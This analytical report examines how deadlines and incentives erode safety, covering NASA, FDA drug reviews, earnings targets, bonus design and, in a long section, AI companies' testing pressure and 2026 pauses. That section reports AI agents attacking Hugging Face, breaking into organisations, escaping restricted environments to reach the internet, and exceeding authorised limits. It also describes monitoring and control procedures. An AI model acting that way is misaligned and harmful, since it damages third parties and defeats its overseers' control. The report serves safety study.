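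NASA had committed to launching an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, they let shuttle flights continue before anyone had solved the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the deadline had begun to influence decisions such as this one. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request.

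This is fairly strong evidence because the board had emails, minutes and schedules from before the accident. But it doesn't show whether managers without a deadline would have stopped the flights, since they had already tolerated foam for two decades. NASA's staff also knew the history of Challenger, so knowing about the normalisation of deviance is not enough to prevent it.

The nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, is a weaker case. After losing the submarine USS *Thresher* in 1963, the US Navy had started a programme called SUBSAFE to make sure that submarines could keep water out and could surface if they flooded. But its shipyards were overloaded and it needed submarines at sea, so it gave *Scorpion* a shortened overhaul in 1967 and postponed some of the SUBSAFE work.

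The Navy's court of inquiry could not establish why *Scorpion* sank. Investigators and historians have since proposed a torpedo explosion, a battery explosion and flooding, among other causes. The postponed work might have saved the crew from slow flooding, but it would probably have made little difference if a torpedo had exploded inside the hull. Pressure to get *Scorpion* back to sea removed a safety margin, but we don't know whether this sank the submarine.

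### Drug reviews and their deadlines

Drug regulation provides better statistics than spaceflight does, because reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide on many similar drug applications under fixed deadlines, and researchers can check years later which drugs turned out to be dangerous.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once an application had missed its deadline, reviewers had much less reason to hurry, because it could no longer count towards the target.

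*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that the new law's deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Under the law, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a drug in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. Before the law, reviewers approved relatively few drugs in the sixth month.

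The effect on safety is more controversial. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

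The FDA found mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). With so few drugs, four or five missing warnings mattered a lot, and the correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

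In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and three other colleagues studied 337 drugs and accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The team suspected that reviewers ran out of time to settle the label and the plan for managing the drug's risks.

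Other researchers have reached conflicting results. FDA officials studied more than 200 drugs, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. Of these, 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. How close approval came to the deadline did not predict either outcome. However, the FDA had an interest in finding no effect, and with only 11 withdrawals the study could easily have missed a real one. A team led by Nicholas Downing found significantly more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*.

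In all these comparisons, drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier from the start, because reviewers may take longer over worrying drugs. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by studying the time of year when drugs were approved. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. No rule required this, and the FDA's financial year ends in September, not December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before the new year.

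Drugs approved in these December rushes had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, though they were no more novel than other drugs. Drugs due for a decision in December were no more dangerous, which suggests that companies weren't timing risky applications for the rush. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and the drugs approved that week had more reported problems in the US but not in the EU.

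The American estimate for December is statistically weaker than the European one with controls included. Reports of adverse effects are also a poor measure of harm, because patients and doctors report more problems with popular drugs, although the American results persisted after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size. They estimate that rushed reviews in the United States and the EU cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that careful reviews would have prevented the extra reported deaths, so it is only a rough guide.

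The evidence makes it likely that rushing the end of a drug review lets some dangers through, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Deadlines may still be worthwhile. Sick patients benefit from getting a good drug sooner, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a faster review could be better overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

### Earnings targets and injuries

Publicly traded companies also face pressure to meet financial analysts' earnings forecasts, because even a small shortfall can cause their share price to drop sharply. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

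Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this pressure increases worker injuries. They focused on firms that had met or only just beaten an earnings forecast, because managers at those firms are more likely to have strained to meet it. They matched earnings with government injury records from 2002 to 2011. The sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to Metroforensics (2017).

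OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of about 12%. With other factors held constant, the rate was 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

Caskey and Ozel found two likely reasons. Injuries at these firms were higher when each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or for longer. Injuries were also higher when the firm had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision. These two factors, measured from company accounts, roughly match Rasmussen's pressures of workload and cost.

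The study can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. A sudden rush of orders, for instance, could raise both profits and accidents. But a very large rush would push a firm well past its forecast, and firms that beat their forecasts comfortably had lower injury rates. Some of the firms that missed their forecasts had presumably pushed their workers just as hard, so the comparison may understate the effect of pressure.

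The link was weaker where managers had a more immediate reason to care about injuries: in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Outside scrutiny seems to help, but a narrow target does harm when a firm can just reach it by cutting corners.

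### When faster work is also safer

Speed doesn't always reduce safety. Downing's team found that drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety problems, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had significantly fewer. A short review is evidently different from a rushed one. Easy cases probably go through quickly, so the finding doesn't mean that reviewers could make a difficult drug safer by hurrying.

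An organisation that hires more people can work faster without skipping anything. The fees that came with the FDA's deadlines also paid for more reviewers, and its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. However, the evidence on deadlines suggests that the FDA didn't entirely avoid skipping work.

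The Californian inspections described in the section on safety rules support the same conclusion, since they reduced injuries without any detectable loss of sales or jobs. At the aluminium company Alcoa, Paul O'Neill made worker safety his first priority when he became chief executive in 1987. By the time he left, the rate of injuries serious enough to cause a lost working day had fallen by roughly nine-tenths, and profits had risen several times over. One company's results during a long economic boom are weak evidence, but the safety work could plausibly have helped profits. To prevent burns from molten metal, a plant has to find out why its equipment malfunctions, and the same faults also waste metal and time.

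An organisation can improve safety and productivity together by fixing hidden faults that harm both, or by adding people or better tools to work faster. The two conflict when it brings a deadline forward without changing its equipment, staff or methods. Near the deadline, the only thing left to cut may be a check whose absence nobody will notice for years.

### Countermeasures

Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. A safety campaign can counter the pressure to save money, but only while somebody keeps it going, because the pressure never stops. Extra safety margins may also disappear as people get used to them. He gives the example of anti-lock brakes, where drivers can use up the added safety by driving less carefully.

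He prefers to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it. A crew that knows exactly how much weight makes its ferry unstable may be safer than one with a cautious limit that everybody has learned to ignore. This could also make the work more efficient, since people wouldn't need a large margin against a danger they can't locate. This approach works best where engineers can measure the boundary. NASA could have plotted seal damage against temperature, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how much a drug reviewer has overlooked.

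Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the effect of deadlines that rush decisions. A regulator could put drugs it approved in December into a "holding tank" and review them again in January before they go on sale. It could also cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. Neither idea would cost much, though both would delay some good drugs.

*Stop-work authority* gives any worker the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without asking a manager. American offshore rules have required it since 2013. It is meant to counter the tendency to keep working unless someone can prove the job is unsafe. But the right alone does little. Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon already had it, and nobody used it to stop the job after the misread pressure test.

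Workers hesitate to stop a job because they can be blamed for stopping even when it was the right decision. Suppose a stoppage costs $1 million, and a worker correctly sees a 2% chance that carrying on will lead to an accident costing $200 million. Carrying on has an expected cost of $4 million, so the worker should stop the job. But in 49 cases out of 50 there would have been no accident, and a manager who judges workers by results will blame the worker for wasting $1 million.

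Toyota's factories deal with this by making stoppages routine. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time. Workers pull the cord often and for small problems, so doing so takes little courage. Stopping costs a drilling crew more than it costs a car factory, but the crew can practise by stopping over minor doubts, so that its first stoppage isn't also its most expensive.

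Organisations can also give the people who judge safety their own budget and let them report directly to top management. The Columbia board found that the shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, so the managers responsible for the schedule also controlled the funding of the people who were supposed to question it. The board recommended a separate technical authority to decide on any departure from the technical requirements, with funding from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Kroll and colleagues also blame business pressure for lapses on the Boeing 737 MAX. They want senior roles for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who are relentlessly critical. They base their case on past disasters, and nobody has tested these roles in a controlled comparison.

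Rasmussen expected modern regulation, which sets goals and leaves the methods to companies, to make the traditional separate safety department obsolete, because safety would become part of every manager's ordinary decisions. He has a point, since a distant safety office may not know how people really do the work. But managers who weigh safety against deadlines every day are especially likely to let their standards slip. It seems best for managers to handle everyday safety while someone without a deadline decides on exceptions to the most important limits.

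Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, the manager in charge of building or repairing a submarine can't waive a requirement alone, because separate technical and safety authorities also have to agree. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only one submarine at sea, *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

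This clean record is much more informative than the shuttle's 24 flights, because at the old rate the Navy would have expected about 20 more losses by now. Submarines have improved in many other ways since 1963, so the record isn't due to SUBSAFE alone. The programme covers only the systems that keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. This narrow scope makes the programme easier to defend against a deadline, because the Navy can delay a submarine for a faulty hull valve without holding it in port for every minor repair.

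## Delivery pressure inside AI companies

AI companies also work to deadlines, but they set most of them themselves. They choose early dates because a rival may release a better model first, investors expect growth, and computers cost money even when idle. These pressures reach the people who test models and check code, though in 2026 several companies stopped work or delayed a model for safety reasons.

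### Where the pressure comes from

Even a rumour about a rival can change what a company works on. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI began the attempt after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one.

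Both companies were also tentatively planning to go public as early as the end of the year, at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. Managers in that position have a strong reason to avoid a late release, much like managers trying to meet an earnings forecast.

The sense of hurry persists even when a company slows down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at an 18 August briefing about OpenAI's training pause, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, partly because of the need to prepare for similar progress outside OpenAI.

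Idle computers add to the cost of waiting. Suppose a company rents computing power for $1 billion a year, an invented figure. If it leaves the machines unused for two weeks, it wastes about $38 million. It can usually reduce that loss by giving the machines other work, but it still falls two weeks behind, which may matter more than the money if a rival is close.

Release dates have affected at least one safety decision. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the executives said the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The workers said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. They spoke anonymously,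 but the New York Times saw messages in which they raised their concerns. We don't know whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much caution competing teams would give up to win.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

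In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

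The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

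s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own AI dangerous.

Knowledge increases the risk in most cases. The following table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the gap in ability between two teams can be up to twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

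| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In a model of an AI race, a team that knows its capability is low can expect to win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety level according to its lead over the second team. If teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Anthropic's revised framework follows similar reasoning, since the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

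The results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own when they are fairly friendly and capability matters little.

The model assumes a single race with one prize, so its percentages are not forecasts. Real companies release one AI system after another, learn from small accidents and can lose customers or face new laws after a bad one, all of which should make them more careful than the teams in the model. But the model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger they create by cutting precautions, while a real company in a hurry may underestimate the danger, as NASA's managers did.

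The prediction that companies become less careful when they know they are close to their rivals seems worth keeping. Published test scores can therefore reduce care, because they show each company how near its rivals are. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, and they prefer to reduce enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims.

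### Time for testing

Companies can save time by shortening the tests they run just before a release. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first big opportunity to apply its new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet the launch date, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

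OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand, and executives had agreed to launch an older, already tested version if the results were alarming.

That fallback was a sensible precaution because it made bad news much easier to act on. But the team also had to warn OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results.

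In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who said this was when the company should be more cautious. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports OpenAI's reply that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

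OpenAI has a point, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but somebody first has to think of the questions. Human testers who explore a model without a script can find dangers that nobody expected, but they need time. Some tests also require training special versions of a model. OpenAI had committed to doing this to find out whether its models could help make a biological weapon, but the Financial Times found that it had done so only with an older, less capable model.

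Testers also often work on "checkpoints", versions of a model that is still in training. In a document about its o1 models, OpenAI writes that outside testers had access for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024, but tested various snapshots from different stages of training. OpenAI says checkpoints are nearly identical to the finished models, while a former technical employee called the practice bad. Early access gives testers more time, but they should repeat the important tests on the version that customers will use.

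OpenAI's announcements indicate that it tested Astra, the model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, for at least 25 days. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that several days of evaluations had left it unable to rule out "critical" hacking ability. On 1 September, it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release in *Path to Astra* (2026), while a new round of simulated attacks was still under way. The 25 days is longer than the week for GPT-4o but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Astra was also the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber risk, so an ordinary release could easily get less testing.

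The effect of delivery pressure also depends on which team the testers work in. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved work on biological and cyber dangers into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article makes the fair point that people can file a central team's warnings and forget them, while engineers can act on what they find themselves. But those engineers also have a product to finish. After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended the opposite arrangement for NASA's most important technical limits.

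### A target to double output

Before engineers add a change to a program, a colleague normally checks it. Engineers call the proposed change a *pull request* and "merge" it when they accept it. If engineers start producing changes much faster, someone has to find time for the extra checking.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and is not an AI developer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

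The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI made each developer about 46% more productive by this measure. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, which suggests that the target worked mainly by getting people to adopt the tools.

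Human review didn't keep up with the volume of code. The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews covered 84%, up from about 19%.

Humans commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they were not neglecting the work. But the total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. As a result, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

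The measures of quality stayed flat. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. The automated reviewers may have done a good job, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. Or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and any code that is hard to maintain. Security holes, for example, may cause no trouble until somebody attacks them, so a company could have many more of them without undoing a single change. Rasmussen described this situation, in which people skip checks and see no effect.

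Software review also has limits that better tools may not remove. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them had no less difficulty keeping up. Some firms have stopped trying to keep humans involved. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

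The same trend appears to some extent at organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. For changes without signs of AI authorship, the share reviewed by a human stayed at about 80%. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when individual contributors were given more weight, so a few very busy people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", where signs of automation were heaviest, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

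Most of the code used to train and safeguard the leading models is private, and companies may check it more carefully than the code they publish. They have good reason to, because an error in a monitoring system could hide a dangerous model's behaviour. Any company that sets a target for output should also set one for depth of review, because staff will otherwise cut back on work the company doesn't measure. It should also decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

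### When companies stop

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for an AI company to stop.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | What prompted it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Two weeks of training for its latest models; its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and warning signs about Astra | After an incident |
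| OpenAI, from 7 August | Parts of Astra's development and its release, for 25 days or more | Its own tests of Astra's hacking ability | Before release |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | It had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations | After an incident |
| Meta, disclosed 15 September | Launch of its Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Before release |
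| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model gained internet access | After an incident |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | Before release |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored each part of this work once that part met new security requirements.

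OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in response to a test result. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule written in advance therefore seems to have had some effect on a valuable product. However, the attack had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have interpreted an uncertain result differently without such a recent attack.

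Anthropic announced its halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The break-ins it had disclosed a month earlier happened during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Meta's delay became public when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argues that companies can make these decisions on their own. The delay partly supports him, but a company that delays a launch when it has little to lose by waiting may still refuse to when a rival is about to overtake it.

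OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI wrote that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but that it found no easy way for them to do this undetected by its monitors.

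OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. It later fixed the weaknesses, but some of them had probably survived the August pause. A company that decides for itself when to end a pause can restart too early, even if it has made real improvements. By late October, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they had found in its monitoring system.

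OpenAI shelved the release in the middle of the September pause. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). As with Astra, the company found the problem in its own tests before customers had the model, but shortly after an incident.

The companies mostly delayed releases because of test results or general concerns, but interrupted training and testing only after a model had got out. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI also slowed its development. Companies naturally ask whether a model is safe when they are about to release it, and safety frameworks developed around that question, whereas training goes on every day without anyone having to decide to continue. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, has accused the company of fixing problems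 only when they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he left because the pace of work made it nearly impossible to change this from inside.

OpenAI would probably have lost much less time and money if its staff had halted one evaluation on 27 June. A monitoring tool alerted the company that day to suspicious activity by agents in the evaluation, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month earlier. The staff on call may simply have misjudged the danger, without thinking about a deadline. By August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research".

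The company did not estimate the cost of those delays, but it estimated that its expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Managers will be tempted to cut this ongoing expense once the memory of the attack fades.

OpenAI's new monitoring procedure also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity after a serious alert. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The engineers who doubted Challenger's launch faced the opposite burden, because they had to show that it was unsafe. Like stop-work authority, the procedure will work only if staff can use it without fearing for their careers.

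Delivery pressure can help safety when a company can't resume work until the safeguards are ready. In August, researchers at OpenAI who wanted their training runs back had a reason to help finish the security work, and the company moved safety research to the new systems first. But the same eagerness can lead people to declare the safeguards finished too soon, so someone who gains nothing from the restart should check them.

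## What organisations reward

Deadlines influence staff mainly through the consequences of meeting or missing them. Managers can easily count products, sales and days of delay, but they can't count the accidents that careful work prevented. If a bonus depends only on the part of a job that managers can count, workers have a reason to neglect the rest.

### One bonus and two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a job with one task, a bonus increases effort, but in a job with several it also changes how the worker divides her attention. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

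An invented case shows how this happens. An engineer divides her effort between shipping new features, s, and checking them for faults, c. The work costs her

s²/2 + c²/2 + 0.5sc

in tiredness and lost leisure, measured in the same units as her pay. Because of the squares, each extra unit of a task is harder than the one before. The last term means that the more she ships, the harder each unit of checking becomes, since both tasks use the same attention.

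The company pays her b for each unit of shipping. Nobody can measure her checking, so it earns her nothing, but she takes pride in it and values each unit at 1. She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as she gets from it. For shipping, that point is where b = s + 0.5c. For checking, it is where 1 = c + 0.5s. The first equation gives s = b − 0.5c, and substituting this into the second gives

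c = (1 − 0.5b) / 0.75

| Pay per unit shipped (b) | Shipping (s) | Checking (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The formula applies only between the first and last rows. Below 0.5 she ships nothing, and above 2 she has already stopped checking.

When the company raises the rate from 1 to 1.6, her shipping more than doubles and her checking falls by 60%. She cares about checking as much as before, and nobody has told her to do less of it. A manager who sees only the shipping figures will think the bonus is a success. In this case, she does one unit less checking for every two extra units of shipping. The higher bonus therefore does harm if a unit of checking is worth more than twice as much to the company as a unit of shipping.

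Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest remedy is a weaker bonus. The harder it is to measure one task, the less a company should pay for results in the tasks that compete with it for employees' attention. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the best contract can be a fixed salary, even when the company could measure the other task perfectly. A fixed salary can work because people do some work without a bonus.

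They use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. A commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, but a homeowner mostly can't, so a builder rushing to earn the bonus would neglect whatever the homeowner can't check. A company that pays for prompt launches also needs to be able to check quality.

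The company could also find a way to measure checking and pay for it. In the invented case, paying an extra 0.3 per unit of checking would bring it back to 0.67, even with the shipping rate at 1.6. Or the company could limit shipping, for example by capping the number of releases. It could also give the two tasks to different people. An engineer who only checks, and values the work at 1, would do a full unit of it however much her colleague earned for shipping.

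The worked case assumes the engineer's pride in checking never changes, so it leaves out at least one danger. If she watches careless colleagues get the bonuses for a few years, she may well come to value checking less.

### Bonuses for low injury counts

Many companies reward safety, but they often measure it by counting injuries. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), about 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low numbers of reported injuries or illnesses. Among manufacturers with 250 or more workers, the figure was 45%.

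A worker can earn this kind of reward by avoiding injuries or by hiding them. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $100 if nobody reports an injury all year. If one of them reports a sprained wrist, all 20 lose $100, and the other 19 will know who reported it. Several experts told GAO that such group rewards create pressure to keep quiet, especially about injuries that are minor or easy to hide.

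The evidence that safety rewards discourage injury reporting is weak. GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and only one looked at rewards for low injury counts. Neither found an effect, but both relied on what workers believed about reporting, and researchers rarely get the medical records they would need to find unreported injuries. The danger is plausible, but GAO could not establish how large it is.

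Employers, like workers, have reasons to keep the injury count low. Some companies ask for a manufacturer's injury rate before they sign a contract. Of the manufacturers that had received such requests, 38% rewarded low injury counts, compared with 13% of other contract manufacturers. OSHA also targets workplaces with many injuries for inspection. An unreported injury can therefore help the employer win a contract and avoid an inspection, as well as protect a worker's bonus.

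Employers can instead reward people for reporting near misses or suggesting improvements, which about 14% of manufacturers did. How a workplace is managed overall probably matters more than any bonus, though. GAO reviewed four studies of how safety culture affects reporting, and three found that workers reported more where the safety culture was good.

### Transocean's best year

Bonuses can also go wrong even when nobody hides anything. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the eleven people who died on it in 2010. The company told shareholders that, by its own measures, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, asked it to explain.

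Transocean (2011) set out how it calculated executives' bonuses. Safety made up a quarter of the target. Half of that quarter depended on the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, and a death counted the same as an injury that needed slightly more than first aid. The other half depended on a score for how severe each incident could have been. A first-aid case scored 1 and a fatality scored 30, but the scale had no higher category for an incident that could destroy a rig. Across Transocean's worldwide fleet, both measures improved on the year before.

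Under the formula, the executives had earned 115% of their safety target. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee cancelled the half of the safety award based on injuries but kept the half based on severity, so the executives received 67.4% of the target. In 2009 the same committee had cancelled their entire bonus after deaths in four regions of the world.

Transocean's executives received 44.8% of their total target bonus for 2010. Part of this was for safety and the rest was for introducing a new business software system, with nothing for the company's financial results. After widespread press coverage, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, as Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

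A bonus formula can produce an excellent safety score in the year of a catastrophe, and the committee's freedom to overrule the formula only partly solved the problem. The evidence does not show that the bonus scheme contributed to the blowout.

### Sprained wrists and blowouts

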